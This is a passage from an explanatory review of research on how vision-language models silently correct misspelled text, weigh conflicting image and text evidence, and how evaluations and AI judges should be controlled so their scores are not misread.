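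Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. On a typical scrambled page, Qwen3-VL-4B got about 2 of the 44 altered words wrong and about 16 of the other 555. On the original page, it would get about 2 of those 555 wrong. The count includes missing words, so skipping a line can add many errors at once.

A similar problem affects *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), which altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text. The median character error rate rose by 10.6 to 42.5 points for five vision-language models and by 2.5 to 6.1 points for two traditional systems. This rise in total errors is weak evidence that the models silently corrected the text because, as the researchers point out, they may instead have had more trouble with unfamiliar strings of letters.

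Lee and colleagues also highlighted one word on each of the 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was:

| Highlighted word | Copied exactly (%) | Restored to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.4 | – |
| Scrambled | 69.2 | 4.9 |
| Similar-looking letters | 62.8 | 6.0 |
| Random letters | 76.2 | 0.0 |

The model never restored a random string, presumably because the string held no clue to the original word. Most of the remaining errors were small misspellings. It's unclear why the model copied only 69% of scrambled words here but 96% on full pages. Perhaps asking for a "word" made it more likely to output a real one.

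In about 4% of cases the model gave an unrelated answer, often another prominent word from the page, such as "robocalls" for "coverage". Lee and colleagues attribute this to the alteration, but it also happened with 2.8% of the unaltered words, so the model may often have read the wrong part of the page.

### Signs in misleading surroundings

On a plain page, a model has only the neighbouring words as a clue to the intended spelling, but in a photograph the scene can be a clue too. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces SceneFaith, a benchmark that tests this with 781 generated images in which the surroundings suggest the normal spelling of a misspelled word. For example, a sign beside a dolphin might read "dolphiin". A red box marks the word, and the prompt asks the model to return only the text inside it. The researchers checked that the word was readable from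 a crop without the scene, and that the normal spelling didn't appear elsewhere in the image.

All 15 models silently corrected some of the words, at rates from 8% to 59%, with an average of 26%. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Literal (%) | Corrected (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 |
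| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5 | 44.4 | 8.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3 | 58.5 | 9.2 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B corrected equally often, but GPT-5.5 copied far more words exactly, because fewer of its answers matched neither spelling.

SceneFaith's correction rates are much higher than those of Lee and colleagues. The models and prompts differ, but the rates are probably also higher because SceneFaith usually changes only a letter or so, which leaves the original word obvious. The effect of word length supports this explanation. Scrambling disturbs more letters in a long word, and in the highlighted-word test Qwen3-VL-4B corrected 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more. A single wrong letter leaves a long word almost intact, and in SceneFaith corrections rose from 14% for words of four or five characters to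 45% for those of ten or more.

CHAOS-Bench, a test introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), also makes small changes. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) explains that it alters one character in each of two or three words on an academic page. The HunyuanOCR-1.5 model did best in the original comparison but reproduced only about 14% of the altered words, and the larger MonkeyOCRv2 model later scored 3.7 points higher. Some of the missed words may be misreadings rather than corrections.

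### How much the scene contributes

A model might correct "dolphiin" without any dolphin in the picture, because the spelling alone suggests the word. To measure the scene's contribution, Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the red box grey and left the text unchanged. In separate tests they cropped the image to the word or blurred only the word. The table gives the percentage of words that four models corrected:

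| Model | Full image | Grey surroundings | Crop | Moderate blur | Strong blur | Moderate blur, grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 18.4 | 54.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 22.7 | 43.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 7.6 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 25.6 |

When the area around the words was grey, GPT-5.2's correction rate fell from 29.6% to 11.0%, and its share of exact copies rose from 67% to 84%. So it could read many of the words it had corrected in the full image. The scene can't explain the remaining corrections, which probably come from the model's expectations about spelling or from misreadings that happened to produce the normal word.

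Replacing the surroundings with grey removes clutter and other text as well as the meaning of the scene. Cheng and colleagues instead kept a full scene in both conditions, using 150 pairs of images. The two images in each pair had the same patch of text in the same position. One scene supported the normal word, while the other presented the string as an identifier, which gave the model a reason to copy it exactly. Across 11 models, the average correction rate was 11.2% in the supporting scene and 6.9% in the identifier scene. GPT-5.2 had the largest difference (17.3% and 7.3%), and two models had none.

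Part of this difference arises because the identifier scene encourages exact copying. When the researchers instead used a mismatched scene from the same category, GPT-5.2 corrected 12.0% of the words, about halfway between the other two rates. All eight models tested this way corrected more often in the matching scene, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

Grey surroundings also aren't always neutral, and can evidently make a model less faithful. In these pairs, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct corrected 36.7% of the words with a grey background, compared with 16.7% in the supporting scene. This may be because a mostly grey image is so unusual.

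### Filling in a word and overriding one

If a lamppost hides the middle of the bakery sign, a model that answers "BAKERY" is filling in the hidden letters without indicating that they are missing. If the sign clearly says "BAKREY", a model that gives the same answer is overriding visible letters.

*Seeing is Believing? Mitigating OCR Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fill in text they can't see, using damaged identity cards, receipts and other documents. Under its scoring rule, a model should copy clear letters and partly hidden letters that a person could still recognise, and leave a blank for the rest. In one example, something covers part of the "e" in "Beautiful" and all of the "ti", so the expected answer is "Beau", a gap and "ful". A model that answers "Beautiful" has guessed the right word but added two letters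 that aren't visible in the image. On this benchmark, GPT-4o scored 30 out of 100 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.

The more the image is blurred, the more the test measures whether models fill in missing letters rather than override visible ones. In SceneFaith, all 15 models corrected more words under moderate blur, and the average correction rate rose from 26% to 37%. But Cheng and colleagues didn't fully check whether the blurred words were still readable, so some of the extra corrections may be guesses at letters that were no longer visible.

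Even a sharp word may be hard for a model to see if it is small. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking corrected 24.3% of words with grey surroundings but only 7.6% in the crops. Both remove nearly all of the scene, but the crops also enlarge small text, so much of the apparent overriding was probably difficulty making out the letters. The models also corrected about 60% of words with a lowercase "l" and "i" swapped, such as "ieopard", compared with 37% for other swaps of similar-looking letters. Before counting an answer as an override, a tester should check that the same model can read the word from an enlarged crop.

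### When a user wants the correction

Many users want the intended word. Someone searching old menus for "chicken" wants to find "chiken" as well, and someone asking what kind of shop has a "BAKREY" sign wants to hear that it's a bakery. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes correction the task, using 1,229 real images in Chinese and English, some with errors and some without. In one image, a cardboard notice on a bicycle has "SEAL" instead of "SALE".

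Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 38 at fixing the errors in an image, measured by F1, which penalises both missed errors and unnecessary changes. So a model may correct text when nobody asked and still be poor at correcting it on request. The two tasks differ, though, because "SEAL" is a real word and the model has to work out from the scene that it is wrong, while "dolphiin" is obviously a misspelling.

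Silent correction is harmful when the exact text is evidence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested models on typewritten documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship, which researchers use to investigate human rights abuses. Although instructed to preserve the spelling, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" and left "permamentes" unchanged. Because the corrections are inconsistent, a historian can't tell which spellings are original. This model had the lowest median character error rate in the comparison (1.72%), so a low error rate didn't rule out inconsistent correction.

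Correction can also change a student's mark. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini transcribed a student's work three times and silently corrected "3 + 2 = 6" in one of them. Telling the model not to correct errors stopped this in the example, but the researchers found that such instructions don't eliminate the problem entirely.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction nearly halved the effect of scrambling on Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate, from 2.04 percentage points to 1.07. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

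Training can help much more. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the small Qwen3.5-2B model partly on pages with deliberate errors and rewarded it for reproducing them. Its recall of altered words on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4% to 60%, and its score for reading ordinary documents rose from 80 to 91 out of 100.

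## Varying text noise and image noise together

Suppose a model gives the text answer on 60% of the conflicting items. It may rely too heavily on captions, or it may weigh both sources sensibly but have received clear captions and unclear photographs. Replacing words in the captions at several noise levels shows how the rate changes as the text gets worse, but the results still depend on how clear the photographs are. A tester can separate these explanations by testing every combination of several text noise levels and several image noise levels.

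The table shows what such a grid might look like for the red bus with a caption that calls it blue. The numbers are invented log-odds, positive when the model prefers the text answer (blue) and negative when it prefers the image answer (red).

| | Intact caption | 40% of words replaced | 80% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Light blur | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Heavy blur | +4 | +2 | 0 |

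Each cell is the sum of the caption's contribution, which is 4, 2 or 0 depending on its noise level, and the photograph's, which is −3, −1 or 0. A tester who used only sharp photographs would conclude that this model follows text if the captions were intact, but that it follows images if they were damaged.

A grid can also explain results that look odd on a single curve. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that as blur increased, a Qwen3 model's accuracy with the image alone fell gradually, but its preference when the image and text conflicted switched sharply from the image to the text. The middle column shows how this could happen. A lightly blurred photograph still points to red when it is the only source (−1), but it no longer outweighs the caption.

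### An experiment with 36 combinations

Barua and colleagues ran this kind of test on 2,765 items. These include the 2,000 from *Words or Vision*, half about documents and half about photographs. The other 765 came from RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote these as open questions and wrote a false passage for each. In one item, the image shows a green traffic light and the passage says the lights are red.

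The experiment replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words in each text and blurred each image with a radius of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The text noise was nested, so words replaced at one level were also replaced at every higher level. Combining the text and image levels gave 36 versions of each item. The experiment tested four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

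Before adding blur, the researchers resized every image to about 276,000 pixels so that a given blur radius would be roughly comparable across datasets. The document scans originally had about 15 times as many pixels, so resizing shrank their letters to about a quarter of their original height. This may partly explain why the lightest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image answer to the text answer on documents, while its preference changed more gradually on photographs.

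The measure is the log-odds preference:

preference = log [ P(text answer | image, text, question) / P(image answer | image, text, question) ]

The researchers averaged log-probability over the tokens in each answer so that longer answers would not be at a disadvantage. As expected, damaging the text shifted preferences towards the image answer, and blurring the image shifted them towards the text answer. But these shifts alone don't show whether a model follows the text because the text is strong evidence or because the model gives text extra weight.

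### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

To separate the two, Barua and colleagues started from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. For the bus, with both sources present, it gives:

preference = log [ P(image, text | blue) / P(image, text | red) ] + prior

The fraction compares how likely this photograph and caption would be if the bus were blue with how likely they would be if it were red. The prior is the log-odds of the two answers given only the question.

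The next step assumes that the sources are independent given the answer. Once we know the bus's true colour, the caption then tells us nothing more about what the photograph looks like. This would fail if, for example, someone had written the caption after looking at the same badly lit photograph, because the two sources would tend to be wrong together. If the assumption holds, the fraction splits into two parts:

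preference = text evidence + image evidence + prior

A model doesn't report how probable a caption would be if the bus were blue, so a tester can't observe the evidence terms directly. But the same rule applies when the model receives only one source:

preference with the text alone = text evidence + prior

preference with the image alone = image evidence + prior

The tester therefore measures the model's preference with the text alone, with the image alone, and with neither. The preference with neither is the prior, and the tester subtracts it from the other two measurements because their sum would otherwise count it twice.

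The earlier example used invented odds of 50 to 1 for blue from the caption, 20 to 1 for red from the photograph and 2 to 1 for red from the prior. Written as odds in favour of blue, their natural logarithms are 3.91, −3.00 and −0.69. These add up to 0.22, so the model slightly favours blue.

This sum assumes that each source moves the preference as much in combination as it does alone. Barua and colleagues dropped that assumption and gave each source a weight, which is the same for every item in a dataset:

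preference = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

A text weight of 0.5 and an image weight of 0.8 would reverse a model's answer about the bus. The same evidence would then give log-odds of 0.5 × 3.91 − 0.8 × 3.00 − 0.69 = −1.13, or about 3 to 1 in favour of red.

### Predicting combinations the fit had not seen

To check the weighted sum, Barua and colleagues compared it with four other rules. In the first, the model follows whichever source makes it more confident. The second adds the evidence from both sources with weights equal to 1. The third includes an interaction term (text evidence × image evidence), in case the effect of the text depends on how strongly the image favours an answer, which would break the independence assumption. The fourth gives the prior its own weight and adds a constant.

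For each model and dataset, they fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was damaged. They then used those weights to predict preferences on different items in the 25 combinations in which both were damaged. In the invented grid, this means predicting the four lower-right cells from the other five. For example, the prediction for the middle cell is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in preferences between items and combinations that each rule predicted. A perfect prediction would score 1.

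| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident source only | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Sum with both weights at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with free prior weight and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The weighted sum did much better than following one source or using equal weights, and the extra terms hardly helped. A random forest, which can learn almost any relationship between the measurements, improved R² by at most 0.015 over the weighted sum when the researchers fitted both on all 36 combinations. So a more complicated rule based on the same three measurements would probably not do much better.

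The rule uses the model's separately measured responses to each damaged text and each blurred image, rather than the noise levels, to predict how the model will combine them.

Qwen3.5-4B gives the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires. When the prior's weight was a free parameter in the fit, its fitted value was 0.53 to 0.66 for this model and close to 1 for the others.

Gemma3-4B's lower R² may be partly a measurement problem. Its probabilities depend heavily on the form of the answer. For example, it might generate "No" while giving "no" almost no probability. The researchers therefore started its answers with "The answer is", but used a different opening when they measured the prior. If the two openings favour different answers, subtracting the measured prior doesn't completely remove the prior's effect.

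Barua and colleagues then tested whether the weights would work for other kinds of damage. They blacked out randomly chosen pixels and had a language model weaken the passages while keeping them fluent. In one original passage, the brand name "Rossignol" was clearly visible on a pair of skis. In later versions the name was faintly visible, then only part of the lettering was visible, and the last version didn't mention a brand.

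The weights from the original grid predicted preferences on the new grid almost as well as weights fitted to the new grid. The largest loss in R² was 0.021, for Qwen3.5-4B (0.785 compared with 0.806). The ratio between the text and image weights changed by less than 10% in every case, including three larger models.

The text weights were similar for random words and fluent passages, which is some evidence that most of the effect of broken grammar already appears when the model receives the text alone. If having an image for comparison made a model rely even less on ungrammatical text, the weight should have been lower for random words.

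### Following the text while giving the image more weight

A model can follow the text even when it gives the image more weight, if the text provides stronger evidence. On VQAv2, Qwen3.5-4B's text weight was only 0.563 times its image weight, but with undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 2.03 times as strong as the image evidence. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.14, so the text contributed more to the answer.

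The full calculation for Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged inputs is:

| Dataset | Text weight × evidence | Image weight × evidence | Text / image contribution | Prior | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 0.542 × 4.36 = 2.36 | 0.820 × −3.03 = −2.48 | 0.95 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| VQAv2 | 0.426 × 6.13 = 2.61 | 0.756 × −3.01 = −2.28 | 1.14 | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| RealworldQA | 0.477 × 4.77 = 2.27 | 0.707 × −1.65 = −1.17 | 1.94 | −0.10 | +1.00 |

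On DocVQA, the image contributed slightly more than the text, but the prior brought the predicted average to almost exactly even. The model actually leaned towards the image, so the rule isn't precise enough to predict such close cases. On RealworldQA, the weights were similar to those for the other datasets, but the image evidence was much weaker and the model followed the text.

Barua and colleagues' results suggest that much of the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported comes from strong text evidence. For all four models and three datasets, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Gemma3-4B followed the text more than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its text weight was only 0.96 to 1.27 times its image weight.

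Some of the fitted weights may be too low, because random error in a measurement tends to pull its weight towards zero. To check this, the researchers fitted the rule to averages over many items, where such errors partly cancel out. On VQAv2 and RealworldQA, the image weights rose to between 0.84 and 1.12, while the text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash stayed between 0.55 and 0.66. These two models therefore seem to give image evidence nearly full weight and to discount text.

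Both methods show a clear bias towards text only for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQAv2, where the weight ratio is 1.45 for individual items and 1.27 for averages. "Blind faith" is a fairer description for that case, although the false text was also stronger evidence than the image.

The strength of the text evidence depends on the items. These passages state an answer outright, while the model has to work out the other answer from the image. With undamaged inputs, the text alone led models to favour the intended answer on 92–96% of items, compared with 69–91% for the image alone. Items where the model misreads the image, or where the image's label is wrong, lower the average image evidence. This probably explains some of the gap on RealworldQA, where the image measurement agreed with the label least often. A test with vague captions and simple photographs could easily produce stronger evidence from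 the image.

Strong evidence also doesn't make it correct to follow the text. A text weight of 1 means that the model relies on the passage as much as it would without an image. The weight should be lower if the prompt includes a warning that the text may be wrong, as Deng and colleagues' prompt did, and 0 if only the image counts. Barua and colleagues' prompt included no such guidance. Their model therefore helps explain why false text is persuasive, but the resulting answers would still be errors in a task where the image is authoritative.

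### Uncertainty measured one source at a time

A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had also argued in *When Modalities Conflict* that text-following rates reflect both a model's preference and how easy each source is. They varied the difficulty of the images and text without corrupting either. The images ranged from a single coloured shape to a small target among 70 other shapes, and the conflicting text ranged from "The square is blue" to a statement that the square has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

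They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. They gave the model each source separately and calculated:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) / (text entropy + image entropy)

For example, a text entropy of 0.2 and an image entropy of 0.6 give −1, so the model is more certain from the text than from the image.

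In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. Zhang and colleagues also found each model's balance point, the relative uncertainty at which it follows each source half the time. A negative balance point indicates a preference for images, because the text has to be less uncertain than the image for the model to follow both equally often. The Qwen models had negative balance points, and the LLaVA models had balance points near zero or positive.

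Ranking models by balance point can reverse a ranking based on how often they follow the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, largely because more of these images were easy for it. But Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point and kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

Zhang and colleagues call the balance point a model's inherent preference, but it moved significantly between datasets. One possible reason is that the formula depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.06 also give −1, even though the model is then almost certain from either source. Entropy also doesn't show which answer the model is certain about. Barua and colleagues use evidence terms that include the strength and direction of each source, and they treat the prior separately. Their weights vary between datasets too, but Qwen3.5-4B's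 ratio stayed between 0.56 and 0.68 on all three datasets.

Ghosh and colleagues damaged the image or the text at four levels while keeping the other clean, so they did not test cases where both were damaged. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved further away from damaged text than from damaged images. On charts and written reports, all six moved further away from damaged images. This reversal remained after they adjusted for how much accuracy each source lost on its own, and when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables.

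This could mean that models weigh the sources differently in the two tasks, but it could also come from differences in the strength of the evidence that accuracy doesn't measure. A model that favours the right answer by 100 to 1 and one that favours it by 3 to 1 both answer correctly, but a conflicting source will change the second model's answer far more easily. Measuring the strength of the evidence for each item would help distinguish these explanations.

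### Other models and other kinds of answer

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, fitted a similar weighted sum to four other open models, using false documents and three levels of blur. They asked each question with the two answers in both orders and used the differences to correct the weights for measurement error. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 0.68 for InternVL3-8B, 0.94 for Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.23 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 1.32 for a 0.5B LLaVA model. The two LLaVA models therefore give text more weight than the image, so the strength of the text evidence can't fully explain how often they follow the text.

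Basavaraj and Chandel also built pairs of items with the sources swapped. If one item has a picture of a dog and a document about a cat, its partner has a picture of a cat and a document about a dog. LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the text in both items for 41% of pairs and the image in both for 19%. In another 41%, it gave the same answer to both items, such as "dog", which suggests that the answer came from its prior. That answer matches the text in one of the two items, so an ordinary text-following rate counts half of these answers as following the text.

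The accuracy losses from image blur and false documents don't add up, even if the evidence from images and text does in log-odds. With a correct document, InternVL3-8B scored 93% on sharp images and 97% on heavily blurred ones, so blur did no harm. Adding 20 false documents reduced its score on sharp images to 49%. If accuracy losses added up, the model would score about 53% with both blur and false documents, but the reported interaction implies a score of about 10%.

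An additive rule can produce this result, in which neither change alone makes the model wrong but both together do. Suppose the model is right when the contributions sum to more than zero, and that the image contributes 2 and the correct document 4. Blurring the image removes its 2 and leaves 4, so the model is still right. If the false documents change the documents' total contribution to −1, the sum with a sharp image is +1, and the model is again right. With the image blurred as well, the sum is −1 and the model is wrong.

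In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that take text, images and sound. When the images were very noisy, every model was less accurate with mildly corrupted text than with heavily corrupted text. Perhaps mildly corrupted text still seems usable but points to the wrong answer. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, and we can't tell from accuracy on text and images together whether the mildly corrupted text was more misleading or the models gave it more weight.

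With numerical answers, researchers can tell whether a model blends two sources or picks one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) crossed six levels of image noise with six levels of vagueness in the text. Six models estimated a marker's position on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that gave a range. All of them gave the image more weight when it was more reliable relative to the text, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would.

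Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 can therefore mean that a model copied the text most of the time and used the image the rest. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barua and colleagues' finding that models combine the sources, because a model's probabilities can shift smoothly with the evidence even though it outputs only the most probable answer.

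*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models, many of which gave blurred images less weight. But GPT-5 Mini relied too much on the image in a maze task that it could solve almost perfectly from the text. The paper also found less support for a simple weighted average in some larger models. A random forest predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined estimates better than any of the weighted averages did, so the model may combine sources in a more complicated way.

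### Forced choices, reasoning and larger models

The log-odds preference can't represent a refusal or a third answer. Two models could both favour blue over red by 3 to 1, even if one puts nearly all its probability on those two colours and the other puts most of its probability on "I can't tell".

The log-odds preference also describes an immediate answer, while many current models reason before answering. Barua and colleagues therefore had the four models reason about 100 items per dataset at every combination of noise levels before choosing between the two answers. They asked each question twice with the letters swapped, and kept the 75–80% of cases in which the model chose the same answer both times. In these cases, the choice matched the log-odds preference 75–82% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 82–94% in the third of cases with the strongest preferences, but only 63–69%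 in the third with the weakest. This check still offered the models only two answers.

The same rule worked about as well for larger models from three of the families. On unseen combinations, R² was 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.82 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.76 for Gemma3-12B. On VQAv2, the 3B Qwen2.5-VL model was biased towards text, but the 7B version weighted text and images almost equally. Gemma3-12B weighted images more heavily than text on all three datasets, unlike the 4B version. Text evidence was still 1.2 to 3.4 times as strong as image evidence for all three models.

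None of these models has more than 12 billion parameters. Basavaraj and Chandel also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only through its written answers, because it doesn't provide token probabilities. It scored 96.8% with correct documents and 60.2% with contradictory ones, and followed the false text on 33.8% of items. Without the probabilities, it's unclear whether its reliance on the false text came from strong text evidence or from a high text weight.

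## Controls that keep a score from being misread

Suppose a tester edits photographs of red buses to make the buses blue, and a model changes its answer on 30% of them. It's tempting to conclude that the model uses the image 30% of the time. But some answers might have changed even if the tester had only saved the file again, and on other items the model may not have registered the edit. A sound test needs several controls to separate these possibilities:

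| Control | What the model receives | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless re-encoding | The same picture, saved again | That answers changed because of the edit, when they change anyway |
| Blank image | A plain grey or black picture | That the model needed a picture, when it answers the same without one |
| Mismatched image | The picture from another item | That a reaction to a missing picture shows use of what pictures contain |
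| Edit that makes the false text true | The same picture with one detail changed | That a reaction to a different picture shows use of the relevant detail |
| Text-only run | No picture | That a correct answer came from the picture, when the text gives it away |

### Answers that change for no good reason

Small changes to an image can change a model's answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that shifting images sideways by up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still have this problem. On a multi-step reasoning benchmark, subtle changes in exposure flipped 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 47.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

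The size of this effect depends on how the tester counts. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each image, most of them harmless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its original answer on 7% of these versions, but 36% of the images had at least one version that changed the answer. If the main test uses one edited version per item, the control should also use one harmless version.

The harmless version should go through the same processing as the edited one. For example, the image editor in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) outputs squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the control images should have that size too. Otherwise, resizing could cause some of the changes in the model's answers. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* that even small resizes can turn correct answers into errors.

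Some models also give different answers to the same image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose driving and flying actions from simulator images. One model changed 77% of its answers when plain grey images replaced the originals, and a standard significance test gave p < 0.0001. But it changed 79% when it received the original images a second time, so the grey images had no measurable effect.

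### Running the questions without an image

A text-only run measures how many answers a model can get from the question and context alone. The tester should leave the question unchanged and not mention that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. A run with that instruction therefore underestimates how much a model can get right without the image.

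Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. Lucky guesses probably account for much of that. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models used for filtering. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. It had already answered all of them wrong without the images, so it would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers. Scores on a filtered set are useful for comparing the models involved, but they don't measure each model's visual ability.

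### A test of models that judge reasoning

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) combines all five controls. The models in the study act as judges, scoring a written chain of reasoning about an image. Developers use such judges to filter training data and to reward other models during training, so a judge that ignores images can spread errors widely.

Each chain of reasoning has a correct version and a corrupted version with one false claim about the image, such as that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is red. The corrupted text is still fluent, so only the image should reveal the error. The researchers then edit the image to make the tallest bar blue. A judge that uses the image should reject the corrupted version when shown the original chart and accept it when shown the edited one.

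The Verdict Grounding Score measures how often this happens:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding

The judge sees the corrupted version in both cases. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does a judge that is always wrong, because the verdicts of both change every time. The score therefore measures whether a judge uses the image, not whether it is accurate.

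The second measure uses only the original image:

detection rate = share of items where the judge scores the correct version above the corrupted one

The study covers nine judges: five open-weight models and four proprietary ones, the newest of which is Gemini-3.5-Flash. It uses 100 items from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. Nine judges and four datasets give 36 pairs of scores.

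### Why a low grounding score can mislead

If the judge doesn't perceive an edit to the chart, the edit can't change its verdict. Suppose the judge still identifies the red bar as the tallest after the edit. It will again reject the claim that the blue bar is the tallest. A judge that never looks at charts would also give the same verdict twice, so the grounding score can't distinguish between the two judges. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound.

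They estimate its size by making two main assumptions. The first is that the verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading of the disputed detail matches the claim. The second is that the judge never misreads the original detail as exactly the false value in the corrupted version. It follows that:

- The detection rate is the share of original images that the judge reads correctly.
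- The share of verdicts that change after the edit is the share of edited images that it reads correctly.

The difference between these two shares is the edit-miss rate. Since the grounding score already has the harmless changes subtracted from it, the formula is:

edit-miss rate = detection rate − grounding score − changes under harmless re-encoding

Gemini-3.5-Flash had an average detection rate of 0.87 and an average grounding score of 0.70, and it changed 3% of its verdicts after a harmless re-encoding. Its edit-miss rate is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14, meaning it read 87% of the original images correctly but only 73% of the edited ones.

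Unstable verdicts can lower a grounding score more than missed edits do. Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers tested separately, had a detection rate of 0.21 on ChartQA and a grounding score of 0.04. Of the 0.17 difference, 0.11 comes from verdicts that changed after a harmless re-encoding, and the remaining 0.06 is the edit-miss rate.

The edit-miss rate is the percentage of items on which a judge read only the original image correctly, minus the percentage on which it read only the edited image correctly. If those figures were 20% and 6%, the rate would be 14%, although the judge had missed at least 20% of the edits. A rate near zero therefore doesn't prove that the judge detected nearly every edit.

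The second assumption also fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in HallusionBench and MathVista. If the judge misreads a "yes" answer, it must read it as "no", which is the false value. Gemini-3.5-Flash's averages include both datasets, so 0.14 is a rough estimate. On ChartQA, where the assumption is more reasonable, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.61 − 0.00 = 0.11.

The theory predicts that the grounding score won't exceed the detection rate unless the edit makes the detail easier to read. This held in 35 of the 36 cases, and the exception had only 16 items. Khanbayov and Kurban developed the theory after they had seen this pattern, so they also wrote down a prediction for Qwen3-VL-8B before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets. Across the 18 cases from ChartQA and HallusionBench, judges read edited images correctly about half as often as original ones (median ratio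 0.54).

### Six false alarms

Suppose an auditor rejects any judge with a grounding score below 0.20 on the grounds that it doesn't use the image. Khanbayov and Kurban count this as a false alarm if the judge's detection rate is above 0.5. If only the image reveals which version is correct, a judge that ignores it can prefer the correct version at most half of the time. Six of the 36 cases meet this definition. The last column is a 95% interval for the detection rate, calculated with Wilson's method:

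| Judge and dataset | Items | Grounding score | Detection rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85–1.00 |
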